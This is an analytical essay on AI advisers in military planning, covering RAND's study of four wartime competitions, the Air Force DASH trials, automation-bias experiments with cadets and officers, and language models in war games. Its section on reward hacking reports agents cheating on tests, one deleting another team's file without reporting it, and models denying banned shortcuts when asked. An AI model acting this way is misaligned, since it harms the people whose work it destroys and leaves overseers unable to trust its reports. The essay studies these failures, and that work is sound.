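Mathematicians can check an answer, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 independent attempts have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct answer, and checking shows which one it is.

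A general with 500 plans, five of them good, has no such check. Picking at random gives him a 1 percent chance of a good plan. A war game or simulation can help even if it is unreliable. Suppose it passes all five good plans and wrongly passes 5 percent of the 495 bad ones, or about 25. A plan picked at random from the 30 that pass has about a one in six chance of being good. That is far better than 1 percent, but the general will still probably choose a bad plan. Unlike the mathematician, he may never find out whether one of the rejected plans would have worked better.

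Developers can also use checkable answers to train a model. They can reward it for correct proofs millions of times, but wars are too rare to provide that many examples. Simulated battles can provide as many as developers want, but a model trained on them learns the simulation's rules, which a real enemy may not follow.

The answers to some military questions are nearly as easy to check as a mathematical proof. Software can add up whether a brigade has enough fuel to reach its objective, or compare the weight of its tanks with a bridge's recorded limit and give the right answer if that limit is correct. AI's progress in mathematics should carry over well to this kind of work, which takes up many staff hours, but less well to questions like whether the enemy government will keep fighting after losing its capital.

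A mathematical problem also doesn't change when someone finds a pattern in it, whereas an enemy who learns how an army plans will act differently. Mathematical problems usually come with all the information needed to solve them. But Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that governments often lack the data to avoid strategic surprise, because they cannot collect it, the law or secrecy rules keep it from them, or an adversary has falsified it. Brenner expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to eliminate surprise.

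Better reasoning cannot fully make up for missing facts, whether the reasoner is a model or a person. Human commanders also learn from a small number of past wars and can be surprised by new situations, as Israel's were in 1973. A model that is better than a staff officer at thinking of unlikely explanations could be useful in an unprecedented situation even if it is often wrong. Nobody can infer from a model's mathematical proofs how often it would be wrong.

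### RAND's four competitions

In a January 2026 RAND Corporation study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues examined what AI could change if brainpower were no longer scarce in war. They divided war into four contests: centralized versus decentralized command, hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, and cyber offense versus defense.

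Heitzenrater and colleagues expect mission command to survive AI, rather than give way to a single machine directing everything or swarms of robots deciding for themselves. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their reasoning, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, command is limited more by information than by thinking power. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both better at using what they know, but it does not remove this difference.

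Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect many decisions to stay with junior people, but for a different reason. They think the right choice often depends on local circumstances and values that nobody can write into the software beforehand. An army could therefore need mission command even if headquarters saw everything its soldiers saw.

RAND's reasoning is most convincing when communications are poor. If drones and radios gave headquarters a full picture of the front, it would have less reason to leave decisions to the units there. But an enemy with jammers will try to prevent that, and will also attack headquarters directly. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts." The same article warns that leaders may use AI to micromanage anyway. Communications are usually better before an offensive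 than during it, so AI may help central planning more than it helps central control of the fighting.

The study's account of deception matters even more for AI decision support, because it suggests that both armies could get better at reasoning without either getting a clearer view of the other. Heitzenrater and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines," AI systems that could help an army hide by coordinating decoys, sending fake radio traffic, moving troops when no satellite is overhead and revealing some real units at moments that add to the confusion. Past deceptions often depended on a few talented amateurs, like the people who invented phantom armies before D-Day, but AI could make such methods routine.

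The study supports this with two arguments. The first is that combining reports from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the exact answer quickly as the problem grows. But planning the best routes for a fleet of delivery vans is also NP-hard, and companies do it well enough every day with approximate methods. The stronger argument is that a computer cannot analyze information it does not have. If an army's decoys look exactly like its real launchers to every sensor the enemy owns, better analysis will not help the enemy tell them apart.

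Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI will favor large numbers of cheap robots. They base this on Lanchester's square law, which measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 propeller fighter, so three times as many P-51s would have been enough to cancel that advantage. By the same law, 950 simple drones would beat 300 jets that are each nine times as effective, since 950² = 902,500 is more than 9 × 300² = 810,000, and about 304 drones would survive.

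The cheaper swarm wins only if it fights as one body, although ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time." If the jets catch it in two groups of 475, the jets win with about 200 left. Cheap robots might therefore make knowing when and where to concentrate forces more valuable. The caveats about Lanchester's law still apply.

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect AI to help cyber defenders by writing software with fewer flaws. But the AI systems also become targets. An enemy who broke into an army's planning software could read the plans or quietly change the software's advice, which might do more damage than destroying it.

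### When an adviser pursues its score

Even an AI adviser with good information may pursue the wrong goal. Developers train many models by scoring their behavior and making high-scoring behavior more common. If the score only roughly matches what people want, a model can learn to raise the score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, so the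 rate of cheating depends heavily on the model.

An AI military adviser could learn to score well in training without giving good advice. If developers trained it to win simulated battles, it might exploit a flaw in the simulation, such as an enemy that never moves its reserves. If they trained it on officers' ratings, it might learn to write plans that officers like. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of AI-assisted planning for air missions, Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that the choice of score can drastically change an AI's behavior, often in unexpected ways. Human staffs also pursue bad measures, but different staffs may pursue different ones, while a single flawed model could give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it.

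Gray Swan's percentages do not show how often a military AI adviser would exploit a bad simulation, because its tests cover misconduct that a reviewer can identify, such as a deleted file. A plan that exploits a bad simulation may look excellent until the battle. Asking the adviser whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests and, when asked afterwards, admitted it less than half the time. A headquarters would be safer testing plans in a simulation that the adviser had never trained on.

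### How long an advantage would last

An army with a good AI adviser may soon face an enemy with a similar one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many of the best come from China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the top open-weight model on one index in early December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

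The gap may be larger than that in unfamiliar situations. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models would perform in war. Open-weight models may also cheat more. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the models that cheated most in Gray Swan's test.

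Slow adoption can cancel a lead of this size. Suppose one army uses the best closed models but takes two years to approve each one and install it on secret networks, so its software is 24 months behind the frontier. A rival uses open-weight models that start eight months behind but installs them within a year. The rival's software is at most 20 months behind, so it is more capable even though the rival started with worse models.

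Trained staffs, honest reports and good data about one's own forces take much longer to copy than a model. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect these, along with leadership and doctrine, to separate winners from losers. Heitzenrater and colleagues think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganizes best, even if the other side has better algorithms. A lead of a few months in models could still matter a great deal in a short war like Egypt's in 1967, which was lost in a day and a half, but in a war that lasts years the other side would have time to catch up.

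A rival with the same AI model as an army, or a similar one, can describe the army's situation to the model and prepare for the plan it recommends. The army can make this harder by giving its own model secret information or by choosing at random among plans that look about equally good.

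## Controlled experiments on AI-written plans and the officers who use them

Battle records and historical cases seldom show what the same commander would have done with a different adviser. Experimenters can test this by giving people similar problems with and without a machine's help and comparing the results. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run such trials on software that drafts plans, mostly to see whether the software's advice is fast and sound. In other experiments, political scientists have tested whether cadets, officers and civilians accept advice when they should.

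### How software turns an order into options

Military staffs commonly plan in four stages. They work out what their orders require, develop several courses of action, play each one against the enemy's expected plan, and recommend one to the commander.

In 2024, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory presented COA-GPT, which used a language model for the second stage. A commander described the mission in words and pictures, and the model returned draft plans within seconds and revised them on request. The researchers tested the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II modified to resemble a military operation.

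*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), by an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against relying too much on what software can count. In Vietnam the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead, so units exaggerated the number to please their superiors. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. Software that ranks plans by a score can mislead a commander in the same way if the score leaves out something important.

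A more complete design comes from South Korea. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, would automate all four stages:

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters. It picks out the assigned tasks and the commander's intent (the result the commander wants and how to recognize success), and infers tasks that the order doesn't spell out.
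2. Other programs draw a map of the enemy. They start from how the enemy's doctrine says it deploys, fit that to the terrain, add what scouts and sensors have reported, and estimate where the unseen units are.
3. The software combines possible routes, enemy positions and friendly units into a set of feasible plans.
4. A simulation plays each plan against the enemy's most likely one.
5. The software ranks the plans by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and gives its reasons. The commander decides.

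In one example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. Ridges across its path help the defenders, but attackers can move quickly along the road, which runs in the direction of the advance. The enemy has two companies and a platoon in front and most of another company behind them. The software might propose driving up the road, slipping small groups over the ridges, or doing both at once.

Parts of this proposal look fragile. Errors in the early steps carry through to the end, which is why Park and colleagues want the first step to be the most precise. The map of the enemy depends on the enemy following its own doctrine, but an enemy may not fight the war that analysts expect, as Israel learned in 1973. For large forces, the simulation would give each unit an index of combat power that reflects its weapons and branch. Such an index would have rated Iraq's Republican Guard far too highly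 in 1991 because it would have missed the badly dug positions.

Testing plans only against the enemy's most likely move can also pick the wrong one. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy does what the software expects. Plan X succeeds 80 percent of the time if it does and 20 percent if it doesn't. Plan Y succeeds 65 and 60 percent of the time. The simulation would recommend X, but Y is better overall:

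X: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.56

Y: 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.63

A developer could fix this by simulating several enemy plans and weighting them by likelihood, though the weights would still be guesses about the enemy.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) involve air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other weapons during a battle. The Air Force has divided the process of command into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each of the 2025 trials covered one of those decisions. Programmers from several companies and one military team wrote software for that decision in a week or two, often sitting next to the battle managers in Las Vegas.

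In the first trial, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, and then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The later trials also compared people with and without software.

| Trial | Decision | People without the software | Result with the software |
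|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible and allowed against something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue | Baseline for comparison | Teams decided seven times as fast; the software produced three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full plan, with routes, timing and supporting forces | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of plans viable for the best software |
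| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one captain's account | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The DASH 2 figures in the table come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable." One kind of error was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He attributed some of these problems to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

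Other officials described the same trial differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than human teams, with accuracy on par with theirs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Neither multiple fits the earlier figures, since going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is 120 times faster and 10 options are only about three times as many as 3. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The officials may have been describing different tools or timing different steps. The machines were clearly much faster, but none of these multiples is precise enough to rely on.

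DASH 3 required more complicated plans. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, for example, and each approach needs different tankers, intelligence aircraft and attacks on air defenses. Six companies and the military team built tools for battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The results in the table come from Ohlund, as reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The organizers watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and saw none. An American lieutenant who took part was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools more. The lieutenant rated some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

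The 2026 trials moved toward longer and messier problems. MASH, the "multi-decision" version, passed the output of one company's tool to the next. This is a harder test because one tool's errors carry over to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), unless someone catches a mistake. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives the captain's comparison of work before and after a week with the tools. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described only "initial trends" to DefenseScoop and said the data analysis was still under way.

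The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The event again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's article of the same title gives no performance figures. Ohlund said the program was moving to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people have to weigh trade-offs.

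### What "97 percent viable" means

A plan is viable if a force could carry it out, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel, the tankers arrive on time and the weapon suits the target. A viable plan could still send the bombers where the enemy is waiting for them. Judges can check viability without knowing how a battle would end, so hindsight doesn't distort these scores as it does ratings of past generals. But the scores don't measure how often the plans would have won.

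The comparison also favors the machines because it sets the best software's score, 97 percent, against typical human performance, 48 percent. Picking the best of seven tools raises the score even if they are equally good. If each tool's plans were viable 80 percent of the time in the long run and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 90 percent on average through luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 48 and 97, and the Air Force could fairly reply that it would buy only the best tool. It would then need to retest that tool on new problems, and it would also be useful to know how the best human crew did.

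The handling of weather in DASH 3 also favored the software. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The software therefore may not have had to work out that clouds would blind an infrared sensor. Overlooking such an effect is the kind of mistake that Claude reported from DASH 2.

A commander also needs only one good plan. If each crew in DASH 3 proposed three plans, as in DASH 2, and each plan had an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, a crew would have had at least one viable plan 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86). Plans by the same crew probably share mistakes, so the true figure may be lower. Software can have the same problem, since a tool that ignores clouds may get all ten of its options wrong.

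How much time the software saves depends on how people check its work. If a battle manager needs a minute to check each option, checking all ten takes about ten minutes, more than half the 16 minutes the crew took. If 70 percent of the options are viable, a manager who starts at the top of the list and stops at the first viable one finishes in about a minute and a half on average. In that case the other options add little, and generating 300 per problem is no better than generating ten unless the software also ranks them well.

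Even the headline time saving for DASH 3 is imprecise. Ohlund said the machines were "up to 90% faster," but the drop from 19 minutes to under one is about 95 percent or more. Officials may have averaged over different tasks or used another baseline.

The design of at least the first trial gives two further reasons for caution. Battle managers did the unaided scenario first, so they had more practice by the time they used the software. Practice can't plausibly account for a sevenfold gain in speed, but it might explain a small gain in accuracy. The programmers also built their tools with advice from battle managers in the same event, so the tools probably fit those scenarios better than they would fit an unfamiliar war.

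It's impressive that a week or two of programming could match the human error rate. For one company, a single correction would have raised the share of valid answers from about 70 to over 90 percent. AI models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so a mature tool would probably make fewer errors now than the software in the DASH trials did. The trials are good evidence that software can produce feasible options for a well-defined task much faster than a crew can, but much weaker evidence that a force would fight better with it.

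### Automation bias at West Point

Even a fast and accurate tool depends on people knowing when to overrule it. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

Each person judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds the person answered, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

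The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

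Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. But the cadets were also more likely to be male and to be studying science or engineering, and the public sample dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a decent reason to accept an adviser's answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

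The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the experimenters said the adviser had been tested. They switched answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still going on. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of cases. This is some of the better evidence that the cadets were using advice sensibly, since how well an adviser has been tested should affect how much people trust it.

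### Did the cadets distrust the AI?

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. This algorithm aversion looks far more common than automation bias.

That count probably includes many people who agreed with the AI. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the expected total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds each × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions). The advice was right about half the time, so the AI would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds. The 44.4 percent therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

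Rejecting advice is also algorithm aversion only if the advice is better than one's own judgment. The AI in this experiment was right about half the time, while the cadets had been right 77 percent of the time in practice. They had no way of knowing how bad the AI was, but they were usually better off ignoring it.

Comparing AI advice with human advice is a fairer test of whether people distrust machines as such. The cadets switched answers in 6.5 percent of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human analyst. The public switched in 12.1 percent of cases with the AI and 11.1 percent with the analyst. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this experiment found no sign that people discount advice because a machine gave it.

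### Knowing a little about AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had designed the experiment for an earlier study of 9,000 adults, from which they later drew the 702. The 9,000 came from Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, and from cities in China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own ability.

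If the same holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to a new system could make them worse at using it, by removing their suspicion without teaching them where it fails. The study can't confirm this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. It also had very few people at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

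In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, and the AI always offered some. At a real headquarters, the software often gives its advice first or fails to raise an alarm at all. This design therefore can't detect another important kind of automation bias, such as when a duty officer stops watching a road because they trust the software to report any tanks on it.

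### Higher stakes and senior officers

The stakes of the decision seem to matter. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments found strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

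This task is more realistic than naming aircraft, and the participants belonged to a military that has used such software in war. People may accept a machine's identification of an object more readily than its recommendation to kill. But participants in a study have time to think and know that someone will look at their answers, so an officer with a hundred targets to review before morning might behave quite differently.

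In the Israeli study, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. That helps if the explanations let people separate good advice from bad, but accuracy could fall if they only make people more willing to agree. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

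Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

More senior officers took part in a survey experiment by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, questioned officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, with nine features varying at random, and rated how much they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, where one step in the five-point answer equals 0.25, the main effects were:

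| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Fully autonomous instead of partly under human control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

It made no clear difference whether the AI worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

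Lushenko presents this as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis. The link is weak because the officers judged a military technology in a war that had already begun, and nobody asked them whether to start or end one. *Trust but Verify*, a separate article by Lushenko for the Modern War Institute, describes an experiment with nine varying features as a study of partnering with AI on the battlefield. That description fits the questions better. Lushenko expects the attitudes to carry over between levels of war, but the experiment doesn't test that.

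The descriptions also told officers how many civilians had died and how much the AI had helped, which no commander knows when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Officers trust a system more when fewer civilians die, which is reassuring but not very surprising. The study is best read as a guide to what would make senior officers willing to adopt AI, because it did not measure how well they would use it.

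### When a person and a machine do better together

Armies usually respond to worries about AI errors by having a person make the final decision. This improves results only if the person corrects more mistakes than they add. Lushenko cites research, including work by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone.

The reason is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Let m be the share of questions the machine gets right. The person reviews each answer and overrules a share w of the wrong ones and a share c of the correct ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

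m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

A person and a machine working together beat the machine alone if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. They beat the person alone if the machine's advice corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils.

Suppose the person catches two thirds of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct answers. If the machine alone is right 70 percent of the time, the two together are right about 87 percent of the time. If the machine alone is right 97 percent of the time, the person lowers that to about 94 percent. To improve on that machine, the person would have to overrule less than about 2 percent of its correct answers.

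As machines improve, reviewers therefore need to show more restraint, but they may also become less attentive. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A battle manager who has approved 50 good plans in a row may check the next one less carefully.

A manager's mistakes do less harm when choosing from a list of plans than when answering yes or no. If the software offers ten plans and nine are viable, a manager who wrongly rejects two good ones still has seven left, while catching the bad one could save an aircraft. Human review of plans like those in DASH is therefore worth keeping even when the software is very accurate, as long as there is time for it. The published DASH 3 figures compare machines with people and don't include a score for crews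 who worked with the best tool, so they don't show how much review adds.

The West Point figures also allow a rough comparison with the person working alone. If the AI was right in half of the easy rounds, its advice corrected about 29 of the cadets' answers and made about 20 correct ones wrong. For the public, it corrected about 78 answers and made about 143 correct ones wrong. A slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change the number of corrected answers by a few dozen, so the cadets may have gained nothing overall. But advice that was right only half the time seems to have done them little harm, while it probably made the public less accurate.

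A person adds most when they have information the software lacks. The battle manager who notices that it is cloudy can correct the software's choice of an infrared weapon in seconds. The software can also suggest options a person would overlook. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft for a certain job, when a satellite might do it without endangering a crew. If the person and the software have the same information and make the same mistakes, a second opinion from either adds little, however careful it is.

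Officers who read the machine's plan first may anchor on it, as players in some war games have, and then their review is no longer independent. Asking them to write down their own view first, as the West Point experiment did, would protect against this but use up much of the time the software saves. It therefore makes more sense for a campaign plan than for a target that will move in ten minutes.

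## War games and forecasting contests as tests of strategic judgment

Strategic judgment is harder to test than aircraft identification, where experimenters can show an officer ten aircraft in a few minutes and count the mistakes. Strategy unfolds over weeks against an enemy who is also making choices, and nobody can rerun a war with a different adviser. Researchers therefore use war games and forecasting contests as substitutes. In a war game, people or programs make a series of decisions, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. In a forecasting contest, people and programs give probabilities for real events, and researchers later score the forecasts against what happened.

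### The Army War College exercises

In July 2025 the US Army War College ran two exercises with Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. On July 18, officers on a staff course played a game set in the Pacific. The organizers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at first, but the team began using it as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw after thirty minutes, yet one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team's reliance on the plan delayed changes and nearly made it lose the game.

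In the other exercise, on July 1, Army strategists in training drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator said that students had tended to leave out Taiwan since it faded from the news. Neither Donovan, the scenario, nor the students' papers mentioned it.

Donovan's failure to link China and Taiwan is weak evidence that such models cannot reason about anything without precedent, though Wilcox and Metcalf see it as proof. That link is one of the most common patterns in writing about the region, so a system that only repeated patterns should have found it easily. Donovan may have kept to the material it was given, as the students did.

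Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. One failure in one trial is statistically compatible with any failure rate from 2.5 to 100 percent, and people tend to write up the trials in which something striking happened. Nine months earlier, Wilcox had co-written an enthusiastic Army War College article (2024) about a different kind of AI adviser, used in a war game for 23 generals. When one general asked how long a mechanized battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, the adviser answered about six hours and suggested ways to help the move along. This response led a Marine officer to propose a change to the plan. Neither article gives results for teams without AI.

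AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and a current one would be much less likely to overlook a resource limit in its instructions. A more lasting concern is that the player deferred to the machine after the team had seen the flaw. Better models will make such deference less harmful on average, but not necessarily rarer. The Taiwan case also suggests an easy precaution. A staff can ask a model what the scenario leaves out before showing it the staff's draft, so that the draft does not limit what the model considers.

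### Language models in simulated crises

The main comparison with human experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), tested models that are now outdated. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then had to respond to China's reaction after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each configuration, with one model simulating a whole team of six.

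In a war game designed by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 is the least capable of the three models, so resemblance to experts is not a reliable measure of skill. The game deliberately had no best action, so it could not show whether the experts or the models played better.

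The study did find faults that would matter in an adviser. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what any of the models did, so a headquarters that used one of them to play different enemy leaders would have seen much the same behavior from each.

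Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

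At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war. No model made even a minor concession. In games between different models, Claude won 8 of 12, GPT-5.2 won 6 of 12 and Gemini won 4 of 12.

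The rules help to explain this record. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. In simplified form, side A's gain in a turn was

ΔT = k(a − b)

where a and b are how far each side escalated and k is a positive number. Whatever b is, a higher a wins more territory. Escalation also damaged both sides' forces and risked accidents, but territory decided who won. The models saw the options only as verbal descriptions, without numbers, though they could see after each turn who had gained. Some of what looks like recklessness may therefore be good play under rules that reward it.

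The same problem affects the apparent failures. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. A real government might prefer a small loss of territory to a nuclear exchange, but under the rules GPT-5.2's restraint counted as defeat. In the games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. If its six wins had been distributed at random among its twelve games, the chance of all six being in deadline games would have been about 3 percent. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, and the stakes in those may explain part of the change.

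### Skill or a tendency to escalate

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 used them every time in Payne's deadline games.

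Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. A 2 percent chance per turn adds up to about 20 percent over 11 turns (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20), the average length of a deadline game. That is still far below 100 percent, so the rate of nuclear use must depend heavily on the setting, and a buyer could not look up one fixed rate for a model before choosing it as an adviser.

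The answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something else in others. A staff that asks only once may mistake an unstable recommendation for firm advice. Asking several times takes little effort and would at least show which recommendations change.

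The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. This could be prejudice or sound knowledge of how the two countries behave. The benchmark cannot show which, because it has no correct answers and no human results for comparison.

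The options a test offers also affect how belligerent a model appears. When choosing from a fixed list, two models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues let the eight models reject the listed options on a small sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

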